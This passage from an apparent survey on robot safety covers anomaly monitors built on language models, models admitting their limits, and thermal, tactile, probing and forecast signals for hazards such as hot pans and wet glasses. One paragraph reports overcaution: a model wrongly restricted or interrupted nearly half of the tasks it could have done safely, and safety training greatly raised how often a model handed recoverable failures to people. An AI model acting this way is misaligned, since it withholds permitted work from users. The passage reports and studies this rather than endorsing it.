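Web knowledge can also improve the alarm itself. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, built a monitor with two stages. The first stores descriptions of situations that the robot handled safely. A small language model turns each description into an embedding $e_i$, and does the same for the current scene, $e_t$. The simplest version of the anomaly score is

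$$s(e_t) = -\max_i \frac{e_i^{\top} e_t}{\|e_i\|\,\|e_t\|}.$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and lower when they differ. The score is therefore −1 for a scene that matches a stored one exactly, and it rises as the scene becomes less like anything in the store. The researchers set the threshold so that 95% of the normal observations fall below it. Scenes that score above it go to the second stage, where a larger language model uses a description of the scene to classify the anomaly as dangerous or not.

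Like the distance score tested on SmolVLA, the first stage measures novelty against the robot's own history, so web photographs of wine glasses don't make the robot's first wine glass count as normal. The web-trained embedding helps the monitor group scenes by meaning. In one of the simulated settings, a warehouse conveyor belt, the anomalies included a leaking bottle of bleach. Once the robot's stored history covered enough kinds of object, the first stage was more accurate than GPT-4 at telling normal scenes from anomalous ones, even with an embedding model of only 110 million parameters.

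In a simulated air-taxi setting, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning correctly judged 90% of the anomalies passed to it. It caught 89% of the dangerous ones and raised a false alarm for 10% of the harmless ones. If the same rates held in a kitchen, about 50 of every 1,000 ordinary observations would go to the language model, which would interrupt the robot for about five of them. A novelty alarm alone, with the same threshold, would interrupt it for all 50. Web knowledge would thus spare people most questions about harmless objects that look unfamiliar, such as an unusual garlic press.

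Such reasoning took GPT-4 about 19 seconds per answer in a hardware test, so the robot's controller keeps several escape routes open while it waits. In 500 simulated drone scenarios with a shorter assumed delay, the drone always reached the recovery area that the language model chose. With a planner that ignored the delay, it reached that area in only 23% of the scenarios.

But the language model assesses only scenes that the first stage flags. Like the distance score, that stage treats a hot pan as normal if its description matches the stored description of a cold one, so the language model's knowledge of burns has no effect.

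A successor by Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, makes better use of that knowledge. Foundation models first list things that could go wrong, such as "near human" or "high temperature". For a scene description $\omega$ and a danger $\varphi$, the software computes a distance $d(\omega, \varphi)$, equal to 1 minus their cosine similarity, and flags the scene if

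$$d(\omega, \varphi) < \Delta_\varphi.$$

The threshold $\Delta_\varphi$ is set using safe observations, so that nearly all of them lie at least that far from the danger. The monitor therefore flags observations that resemble a known danger rather than those that differ from past experience. It can treat a ladder as harmless but flag a person standing on one as at risk of falling.

With ten listed dangers and the best of three embedding models, the method caught 82% of unsafe descriptions from a legged robot exploring a room under construction, and correctly passed 98% of safe ones. The average of those two rates was 0.90, slightly better than the 0.87 that OpenAI's o3-mini achieved when queried directly. The result depends heavily on the embedding model, since the average was only 0.73 and 0.66 with the other two.

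A steaming pan would probably lie close to "high temperature", which supports the objection. Setting the threshold from safe observations could undo some of that benefit. If the robot has safely moved many cold pans on stoves, their descriptions may also lie fairly close to "high temperature". $\Delta_\varphi$ must then shrink until nearly all of them pass, which means a hot pan with the same description passes too.

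Later monitors have extended the approach. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) uses images and shows where in them the anomaly is. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) adapted the two-stage design to boats. After an alert, a vision-language model chooses one cautious manoeuvre from a set of safe options, or holds position, until a human operator takes over. They tested it on 40 harbour scenes and in a live run on the water.

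One of their examples is a diver-down flag, which means people are in the water. Software that only avoids visible obstacles can't use that information. The flag is an ideal case for web knowledge because the diver is hidden but a visible sign with a fixed meaning reveals the danger. A label would also reveal the danger of the drain cleaner in the household case, but the bottle has none.

A robot's default assumption about safety matters as much as its web knowledge. *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes a monitor that searches image captions for keywords such as "firearms" and "obstruction". If it finds none, it treats the environment as normal, even if the caption has left out a hazard.

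### Whether models admit that they lack a body

A model could also compensate for missing experience by saying that it has none. In *Knowing What Not to Answer*, Kim, Jang and Kim (2026) tested vision-language models on five kinds of request that they should not simply fulfil. These included requests for something beyond the model's abilities, such as carrying out a physical task, and questions about details in a picture that were obscured by blur, viewpoint, lighting or an object in the way.

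| Model | Admitted it couldn't do the task, by default | With explicit instructions | Admitted the picture didn't show the detail, by default | With explicit instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25% | 68% | 58% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12% | 98% | 47% | 75% |

The explicit instructions described when to correct a false assumption, express uncertainty or refuse. Simply asking the models to think step by step made them less likely to respond that they couldn't do a task, and GPT-5's rate fell from 25% to 9%. Training worked much better, and InternVL3-2B, a very small model, went from 18% to 100% after Kim and colleagues trained it on 1,300 examples.

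These models can evidently state a limit that they don't mention unprompted, but the result only partly applies to robots. A planner connected to an arm can perform physical tasks, so it would be wrong for it to say it has no body. It would need to report that its robot has lifted hundreds of mugs but never a wine glass, and it could get that information only from the robot's own records. A planner trained to disclaim all physical ability would give the same warning for mugs and wine glasses. Also, a better photograph could show the details hidden in the test, but it couldn't show a pan's temperature.

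### When a general rule is enough

One reply to the objection is that a rule about a kind of object doesn't reveal the state of a particular item. That is correct, but sometimes the robot doesn't need to know the state. Let $p$ be the chance that an item is dangerous, $L$ the harm from handling it carelessly, and $c$ the cost of extra care. If the care prevents the harm, it is worthwhile whenever

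$$pL > c.$$

Web text can supply rough values for $p$ and $L$, and neither depends on whether the object seems new to the robot.

When tidying the counter, the robot can handle the drain cleaner safely without learning what the bottle holds. It can keep every unlabelled bottle unopened, upright, away from food and out of children's reach. At worst, this causes a slight inconvenience because some water is harder to get to. The objection therefore holds for the original task, but it fails if the user asks the robot to empty the old water bottles into the sink, because that is safe only if they really contain water.

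The objection is weaker for the pan. If one pan in ten is hot and a burn is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary question, then $pL$ is ten times $c$ and the robot should ask. Web knowledge thus gives the robot a reason to ask that doesn't rely on a novelty signal, and corrects KnowNo's treatment of a burned hand and a misplaced spoon as equal failures. But nine out of ten questions would be about a cold pan. If the robot only has to put the pan down, it can use a heatproof mat instead of asking. Handing the pan to someone has no such safe default, so the objection fails there unless the robot sees steam, remembers that the pan was in the oven or checks the temperature.

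*Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that when neither the current view nor memory settles a safety question, a robot should look from a better angle, run a limited test or ask. It adds that each option has drawbacks and risks.

General caution already makes current models less useful. In *EmbodiSafety*, Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly restricted or interrupted 49.2% of the single-image tasks it could have done safely. Training can make this worse. When Cui and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3.5-4B on 40,000 safety examples, its overall score rose on both images and sequences, but so did the share of recoverable failures it handed to a person, from 7.1% to 55.6%.

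### Knowledge that a planner has but doesn't use

A second reply is that a planner may identify a danger when questioned and still ignore it while planning. The laboratory tests described earlier support this, since models identified hazards far better from a list of options than in their own written answers. The grounding-gap study found a similar pattern with words. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) reports that agents good at completing tasks frequently fail to handle dangers that emerge during the task. Question-and-answer tests can miss such failures because, as *From bits to atoms* (2026) points out, a single action may immediately change the risks.

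*EmbodiSafety* gives some evidence against this reply. Cui and colleagues gave the models ordinary tasks without naming the danger. In the single-image cases that called for a refusal, a question or a safeguard, Claude Opus 5.5 simply went ahead only 4.6% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 6.5%. In the sequences where the right response was to ask for missing information, Claude Opus 5.5 asked a suitable question and met all the other criteria about 78% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra about 82%.

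The list of possible responses may have helped, however, because it suggested that something could be wrong. The wording of the tasks helped too. GPT-5.6 Sol made a fully correct decision in 32.3% of the single-image tasks with only the written instruction, 13.2% with only the picture, and 50.3% with both. An instruction such as "put the pan on the tray" gives much less of a clue.

Developers can reduce this problem by building the reminder into the robot. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* turns general safety norms into specific rules that take effect when the state of the scene and the robot's intended action together create a risk. In *OLED* (2026), a language model writes rules in advance, and a visual model checks them during the task using recent images and earlier reference frames. If those earlier frames showed the pan leaving the oven, the visual model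 could apply a rule about recently heated objects.

### From a correct warning to the right grip

The wine glass shows a different limit of web knowledge. The planner can learn from web data that the robot should carry the glass upright, keep it away from the edge of the table and hold it gently. For the first two instructions, web knowledge does make up for missing experience, because the planner can express them as positions and directions. But "gently" doesn't specify a force, so the action model still has to choose one.

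Current models sometimes fail even to describe safe handling. When Claude Opus 5.5 chose the right response and identified the danger in *EmbodiSafety* sequences that required safeguards, it still proposed inadequate handling 20.2% of the time. The rate for GPT-6 Astra was 27.1%.

Even a perfect description would not determine how hard the robot should grip. In the earlier invented example, a glass needed at least 2.9 newtons when dry and 7.4 when wet. A robot that interpreted "gently" as 3 newtons would hold the dry glass and drop the wet one, and a warning to be more careful might make it loosen its grip. The objection therefore fails for grip force, and a person could rarely supply the right number of newtons either.

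## Signals from sensors, contact and failed predictions

A slip sensor can detect that a wet glass is sliding through the gripper, regardless of how many photographs of wine glasses the planner was trained on. The robot then doesn't need to know the right grip force in advance, because it can detect that the current force is too low.

In the earlier calculation, the image gave no information about heat because a hot pan and a cold one look alike. A sensor reading $z$ that differs between the two states changes the result. If the reading depends only on the hidden state $s$, then

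$$P(s \mid x, k, z) = \frac{P(z \mid s)\,P(s \mid k)}{\sum_{s'} P(z \mid s')\,P(s' \mid k)}.$$

Suppose again that one pan in ten is hot, and that a heat sensor flags 95% of hot pans and 2% of cold ones. A flag raises the probability that a pan is hot from 10% to 84%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 0.6%. In the earlier steam example, the absence of steam lowered it only to 5%.

| Signal | What goes in | What the software computes | What makes the robot stop | What it can catch before harm |
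|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | Thermal camera image | Surface temperature, or contrast with the surroundings | A reading above a limit | The hot pan |
| Grip | Forces on the fingers | Grip force and slip | Slip that continues at the highest permitted force | The wine glass, if that force is too low to break it |
| Probe | Response to a small lift or push | Weight or resistance | A value above a limit, or two probes that disagree | An unexpectedly heavy bottle, but not what is in it |
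| Forecast | Recent images, joint readings and commands | Width of the forecast, or size of its error | A higher value than in most successful runs | Sometimes a slipping glass; the pan only with a heat sensor |
| Unverified property | The task and the facts checked so far | A plan that includes the missing checks | A required fact that no check confirms | The pan or bottle, if a rule names the property and a sensor can measure it |
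| Skill success | The current scene and past attempts | Probability that the skill will succeed | A low probability | The glass, if breakage counts as failure |

### Heat

A thermal camera measures infrared radiation from a distance, so the robot can stop before anyone touches the pan. In *Safe-Night VLA*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told a robot arm to pick up either the hot or the cold one of two identical bottles, which held water at about 60°C and 20°C. In 50 attempts under normal light, an action model with a thermal image succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 32% for one that had only ordinary images. The researchers left the web-trained part of the model unchanged and trained only the part that produces movements, so web pretraining did not prevent the robot from using the new signal.

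*ThermoAct* (Son, Ko and colleagues, 2026) gave thermal images to both the planner and the action model. With these images, the robot turned off a hot hair straightener in 90% of attempts and picked an overheated battery off a conveyor belt in 80%. With only ordinary cameras, it succeeded in 30% of attempts at each task. There were only ten attempts at each. The sub-tasks came in the same order for both versions, so the comparison shows that the action model could use the thermal image, but not that a planner would look for heat unprompted.

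A thermal image can also lead a robot to choose the wrong object. In *Thermo-VLA*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a humanoid robot could remove the cage holding a simulated dead mouse, which was the cage without a heat signal. When they gave the thermal image to the action model π0.5 as another ordinary picture, the robot succeeded in 55% of 20 attempts and sometimes chose the conspicuous warm object instead. Their own system, which splits the image into areas colder and hotter than the background and weights each according to the instruction, succeeded every time. Its success rate averaged 86% over four heat-dependent tasks, but was only 58% when ranking three coffees by temperature.

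These systems use heat to choose a target. To make heat a reason to stop, a designer could forbid the robot to hand over anything above, say, 60°C. That requires a true temperature, whereas Yu and colleagues used uncalibrated images that show only relative heat. Shiny metal is a particular problem because it emits little infrared and reflects the room. In a simple model, the apparent temperature in kelvin is

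$$T_{\text{app}} = \left(\varepsilon T^4 + (1-\varepsilon)\,T_{\text{room}}^4\right)^{1/4},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the surface's emissivity, the share of the maximum possible radiation that it emits. A polished pan at 200°C with an emissivity of 0.1 would appear to be at about 55°C in a 20°C room, and the robot would hand it over. A real camera covers only part of the infrared range, so its error would differ. Son and colleagues describe earlier work with a possible remedy, in which a robot estimates the temperature with an infrared camera and then measures it with a sensor in its gripper.

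### Grip force and slip

Shang, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *FORTE*, built soft gripper fingers with internal air channels that sense force and slip. The fingers measure forces of up to 8 newtons with an average error of 0.2 newtons, and they detect slip within 100 milliseconds. The gripper picked up fragile items such as raspberries and potato chips with a 98.6% success rate. The fingers' measurement range covers both minimum forces in the earlier wine glass example, 2.9 newtons when dry and 7.4 when wet.

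Whether 100 milliseconds is fast enough depends on how loose the grip is at the start. A glass of mass $m$ held with force $F$ and friction coefficient $\mu$ slides a distance of

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(g - \frac{\mu F}{m}\right)t^2$$

in time $t$. The wet 150 g glass would slide about 2 mm at 7 newtons, but about 3 cm at 3 newtons, before the sensor even registered the slip. Slip detection therefore works best as a correction to a grip that is already nearly right, or during a very slow lift.

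The sensor measures how hard the fingers press, not how much pressure the wine glass can withstand. A robot can partly avoid this problem by starting with a light grip and tightening only when the object slips, as the *Exp-Force* gripper did, and by giving up at a fixed maximum force. *Tactile Sensing-based Secure and Gentle Grasping of Unknown Objects* (2026) describes a gripper that works out an object's shape, stiffness and force limits without a camera, and adjusts its grip 100 times per second. But stiffness is a poor guide to the strength of a wine glass, which hardly bends before it breaks.

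Web knowledge can help here by indicating when a robot should grip gently. In *Tabero*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an action model that outputs both a position and a grip force, which a separate controller carries out using force feedback. With gentle instructions, the average grip force fell by more than 70% while task success stayed high. A planner that recognises a wine glass as fragile could therefore reduce the grip force by writing "gently" in its instruction. However, the average force doesn't show how often a real glass would break.

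General-purpose models can read some touch sensors directly, because these sensors output pictures of how the fingertip deforms. *GPT-6 Astra Is a Native Visuo-Tactile Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 19 simulated tasks. On one set of eight tasks, touch raised GPT-6 Astra's average success from 76.3% to 93.8%. On the other eleven, where the model had more camera views, the average barely changed, from 80.6% to 81.8%. The model moved a fragile chip intact in all ten attempts both with and without touch.

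It was weak at judging weight, sorting blocks correctly in five of ten attempts with cameras alone and in four of ten with touch. In some failures, it misclassified a heavy block as light based on a faint sideways pull on the fingertip. The median response took 14 seconds, so a separate, much faster controller would have to catch a slipping glass.

### Testing an object before committing to an action

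A robot can handle an object to get evidence that its cameras can't provide. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) recommends lifting the object a few millimetres, tilting it or pressing it gently, and choosing the test whose result would differ depending on which explanation is correct. In one simulated run in *LIBERO-Agent* (2026), GPT-6 Astra lifted three identical-looking mugs in turn and read the force on the arm. The readings were 8.64, 12.19 and 6.86 newtons, and it correctly chose the second mug as the heaviest.

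Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Nudge Before You Push*, turned such a test into a rule for stopping. Their patrol robot meets boxes that look alike and may push aside only those of up to 3 kg. It nudges a box for a median of 2.6 seconds, including approach and retreat, and measures the rise in force. With readings $s_1$ and $s_2$ from two nudges and a force limit $\tau_F$, the rule is

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases}\text{push} & \text{if both readings are below } \tau_F,\\ \text{go around} & \text{if both are at or above } \tau_F,\\ \text{defer} & \text{if they disagree.}\end{cases}$$

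A robot that defers takes another route or, if there isn't one, asks a person for help.

The researchers applied this rule to 262 recorded pairs of nudges from a real robot. When they averaged the two readings instead, the decision was right in 93.5% of cases, but it approved a push in 8 of the 47 cases with a heavy box. Requiring the readings to agree reduced that to 1 of 47, but increased the number of light boxes the robot would not push from 9 to 43 out of 215.

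A live test applied a simpler force rule to two new, identical-looking boxes weighing 1.47 kg and 5.30 kg, and 15 of the 20 decisions were correct. The heavy box was wrongly approved for pushing twice, both times on a plastic sheet. Resistance to a push depends on friction as well as weight, so a robot relying on touch can mistake a heavy box on a slippery floor for a light one.

In simulated patrols, a policy that judged boxes by appearance approved 55.5% of the heavy ones, compared with 2.9% after one nudge and 1.0% when two nudges had to agree. The simulation made weight independent of appearance, so looking was useless. When the robot relied on remembered measurements and failed to notice any of the boxes that had been replaced between patrols, it approved 16.9% of the heavy ones instead of 3.3%. A kitchen robot could make the same mistake by relying on an hour-old measurement that a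 pan was cold.

Li and colleagues use the method only on containers that the site allows the robot to nudge. A kitchen would need stricter limits, because tilting an open bottle of drain cleaner could spill it, pressing a hot pan could damage a soft fingertip, and squeezing a glass could crack it. The robot should use sensors that work at a distance before those that need contact.

Lifting the bottle would reveal little about what is in it. A 10% solution of caustic soda is about 11% denser than water, so half a litre would weigh only about 55 g more. If the robot misjudged the fill level by 11%, it could not tell the two liquids apart.

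A gas sensor might help identify some products. *COLIP-2* (2026), a paper from the developer Scentience, describes a model that links gas-sensor readings to the objects in view that probably produced them. The model learned these links through text descriptions of smells, without paired recordings of scents and images. It could therefore attribute a chlorine smell to a bottle that looks like bleach when the smell comes from the unlabelled bottle beside it. Caustic soda solution has almost no smell, and a closed cap would block the smell of most other products.

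### When a forecast fails

A world model predicts what a robot's cameras and joints will register next. Its uncertainty is high when it predicts a wide range of possible outcomes, and its error is high when the actual readings differ greatly from the prediction. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested both uncertainty and error as warnings of failure on a two-armed robot that handled cables in a data centre under a technician's remote control.

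Their model takes recent images from the gripper cameras, joint readings and motor commands. NVIDIA's pretrained Cosmos Tokenizer compresses each image into a shorter list of numbers, and the model forecasts a mean $\hat z_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each number in the next list. With $z_i$ for the values that actually follow, the two warning scores are

$$U = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i, \qquad E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z_i-\hat z_i)^2.$$

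$U$ is available before the next observation, and $E$ only after it.

The researchers trained and validated the model on 83 successful runs. They set each threshold using other successful runs, aiming for about 85% of such runs to stay below it. The final test used 7 successful runs and 9 failures, mostly dropped cables, and they averaged the results over 32 ways of dividing the successful runs.

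| Score | Failures detected | Successful runs passed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the forecast | 95.1% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| Likelihood under a model of normal runs | 91.3% | 86.8% | 89.3% |
| Error of the forecast | 87.5% | 88.3% | 87.9% |
| Distance from the nearest successful example | 55.2% | 80.7% | 66.4% |

Each of the nine failures counts for 11 percentage points, so the order of the top three could easily change. The gap to the last row is more convincing. Ward and colleagues think their scores did better because the scores use the recent history of the run. In one failure, the forecast widened before the cable fell from the grippers. It also widened during harmless grab attempts, which were rare in the training data.

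A second test simulated a disc pushing a T-shaped block. The forecast generally widened when the researchers reduced or removed the block's friction, which was detectable only once the block moved. It also widened when they changed only the block's colour, so the score still responds to harmless visual novelty.

A glass that starts to slide could trigger this kind of warning, though perhaps only just before it falls, but a hot pan would not, because it moves exactly like a cold one. To detect the hot pan, the world model would also have to forecast temperature. A model trained only on cold pans might forecast 22°C with a standard deviation of 3°C. The forecast alone would give no warning, but a reading of 180°C would differ from it by more than 50 standard deviations, and the robot could stop before touching the pan.

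In Ward and colleagues' system, only the image compressor came from a foundation model, and they warn that it may carry unknown biases. They did not pretrain the forecaster or its uncertainty estimate on web video, so their results don't settle whether a web-pretrained world model would be falsely confident. There is some reason to expect it, because the video generators described earlier usually ignored a prompt that said the tea was as thick as molasses. A forecaster that did the same could predict an ordinary pour with little spread. Sinha and colleagues also note that generative world models struggle to predict what they have not seen. The forecast error would still reveal the mistake, but only after the robot had started to pour.

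### Treating a property as unknown until a check confirms it

A planner can avoid relying on a confidence score by treating every unverified property as unknown. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, Robotics: Science and Systems, 2026) describes such a system, called HUME. A language model compares the task with what the robot has established and proposes guesses about the missing facts, such as "there may be a drink in the fridge" or "this drink is sugar-free". Each guess starts as unknown and can later be marked true or false.

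The language model also proposes what must be true before the robot can check each guess, such as that it is standing at the open fridge or holding the drink. A conventional planning program then searches for the most efficient sequence of steps. It heavily penalizes any step that relies on an unverified guess, so it usually schedules the check first. If the check fails, the language model proposes another guess and the robot plans again. When told to deliver a zero-sugar drink, the robot took a drink from the fridge, discovered that it was the wrong kind, and found the right one on the kitchen island.

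In a real home, HUME succeeded in 93% of 15 trials. The same planning program succeeded in only 27% when it treated the guesses as facts. A language model used as the planner improved similarly, from 27% to 87%. The researchers repeated failed movements until they worked and sometimes reset objects by hand, so these figures measure planning, not physical skill.

Under this design, a familiar pan would not count as cool merely because most pans are. But HUME looks for missing facts only among those the task mentions, so "clear the stove" would not prompt a temperature check. A designer could fix this by making "the pan is cool" a precondition for handing any pan to a person, but would have to do the same for every property that matters.

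The check itself must also be safe and informative. HUME mostly relies on object detectors and a vision-language model, both using camera images, and these can't confirm that a dry pan is cool. Some of its checks require the robot to hold the object first, which would be unsafe if the pan were hot. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the system can be too optimistic when risks matter, because it can't represent how likely or how harmful a wrong guess would be.

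### Estimating whether a skill will succeed

HUME assumes that the robot can carry out each skill reliably. SayCan's value functions estimated that reliability in 2022. More recently, Godwin trained OpenVLA on recorded successes and failures for the same purpose. Because these estimates are based on outcomes, web photographs of wine glasses do not necessarily raise them.

Li and colleagues base a similar estimate on touch. Their planner converts the measured resistance into a probability $p_H$ that the box is over the limit, in which case it assumes that the push will fail. The expected cost of trying to push is

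$$\bar C = (1-p_H)\,C_P + p_H\,(C_F + C_D),$$

where $C_P$ is the cost of a successful push, $C_F$ the cost of a failed one and $C_D$ the cost of going around. Suppose these are 10, 8 and 60 seconds. Even if the box has an 80% chance of being too heavy, the expected cost of pushing is 56.4 seconds, which is less than 60. A robot that only saved time would push it. Li and colleagues therefore apply the weight limit first and compare costs only for boxes that pass it.

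A household robot needs the same separation, because its estimate of success reflects only what counted as success in training. If the robot practised handing over cold pans, and every pan that reached the person's hand counted as a success, its estimate would be high for a hot pan too.
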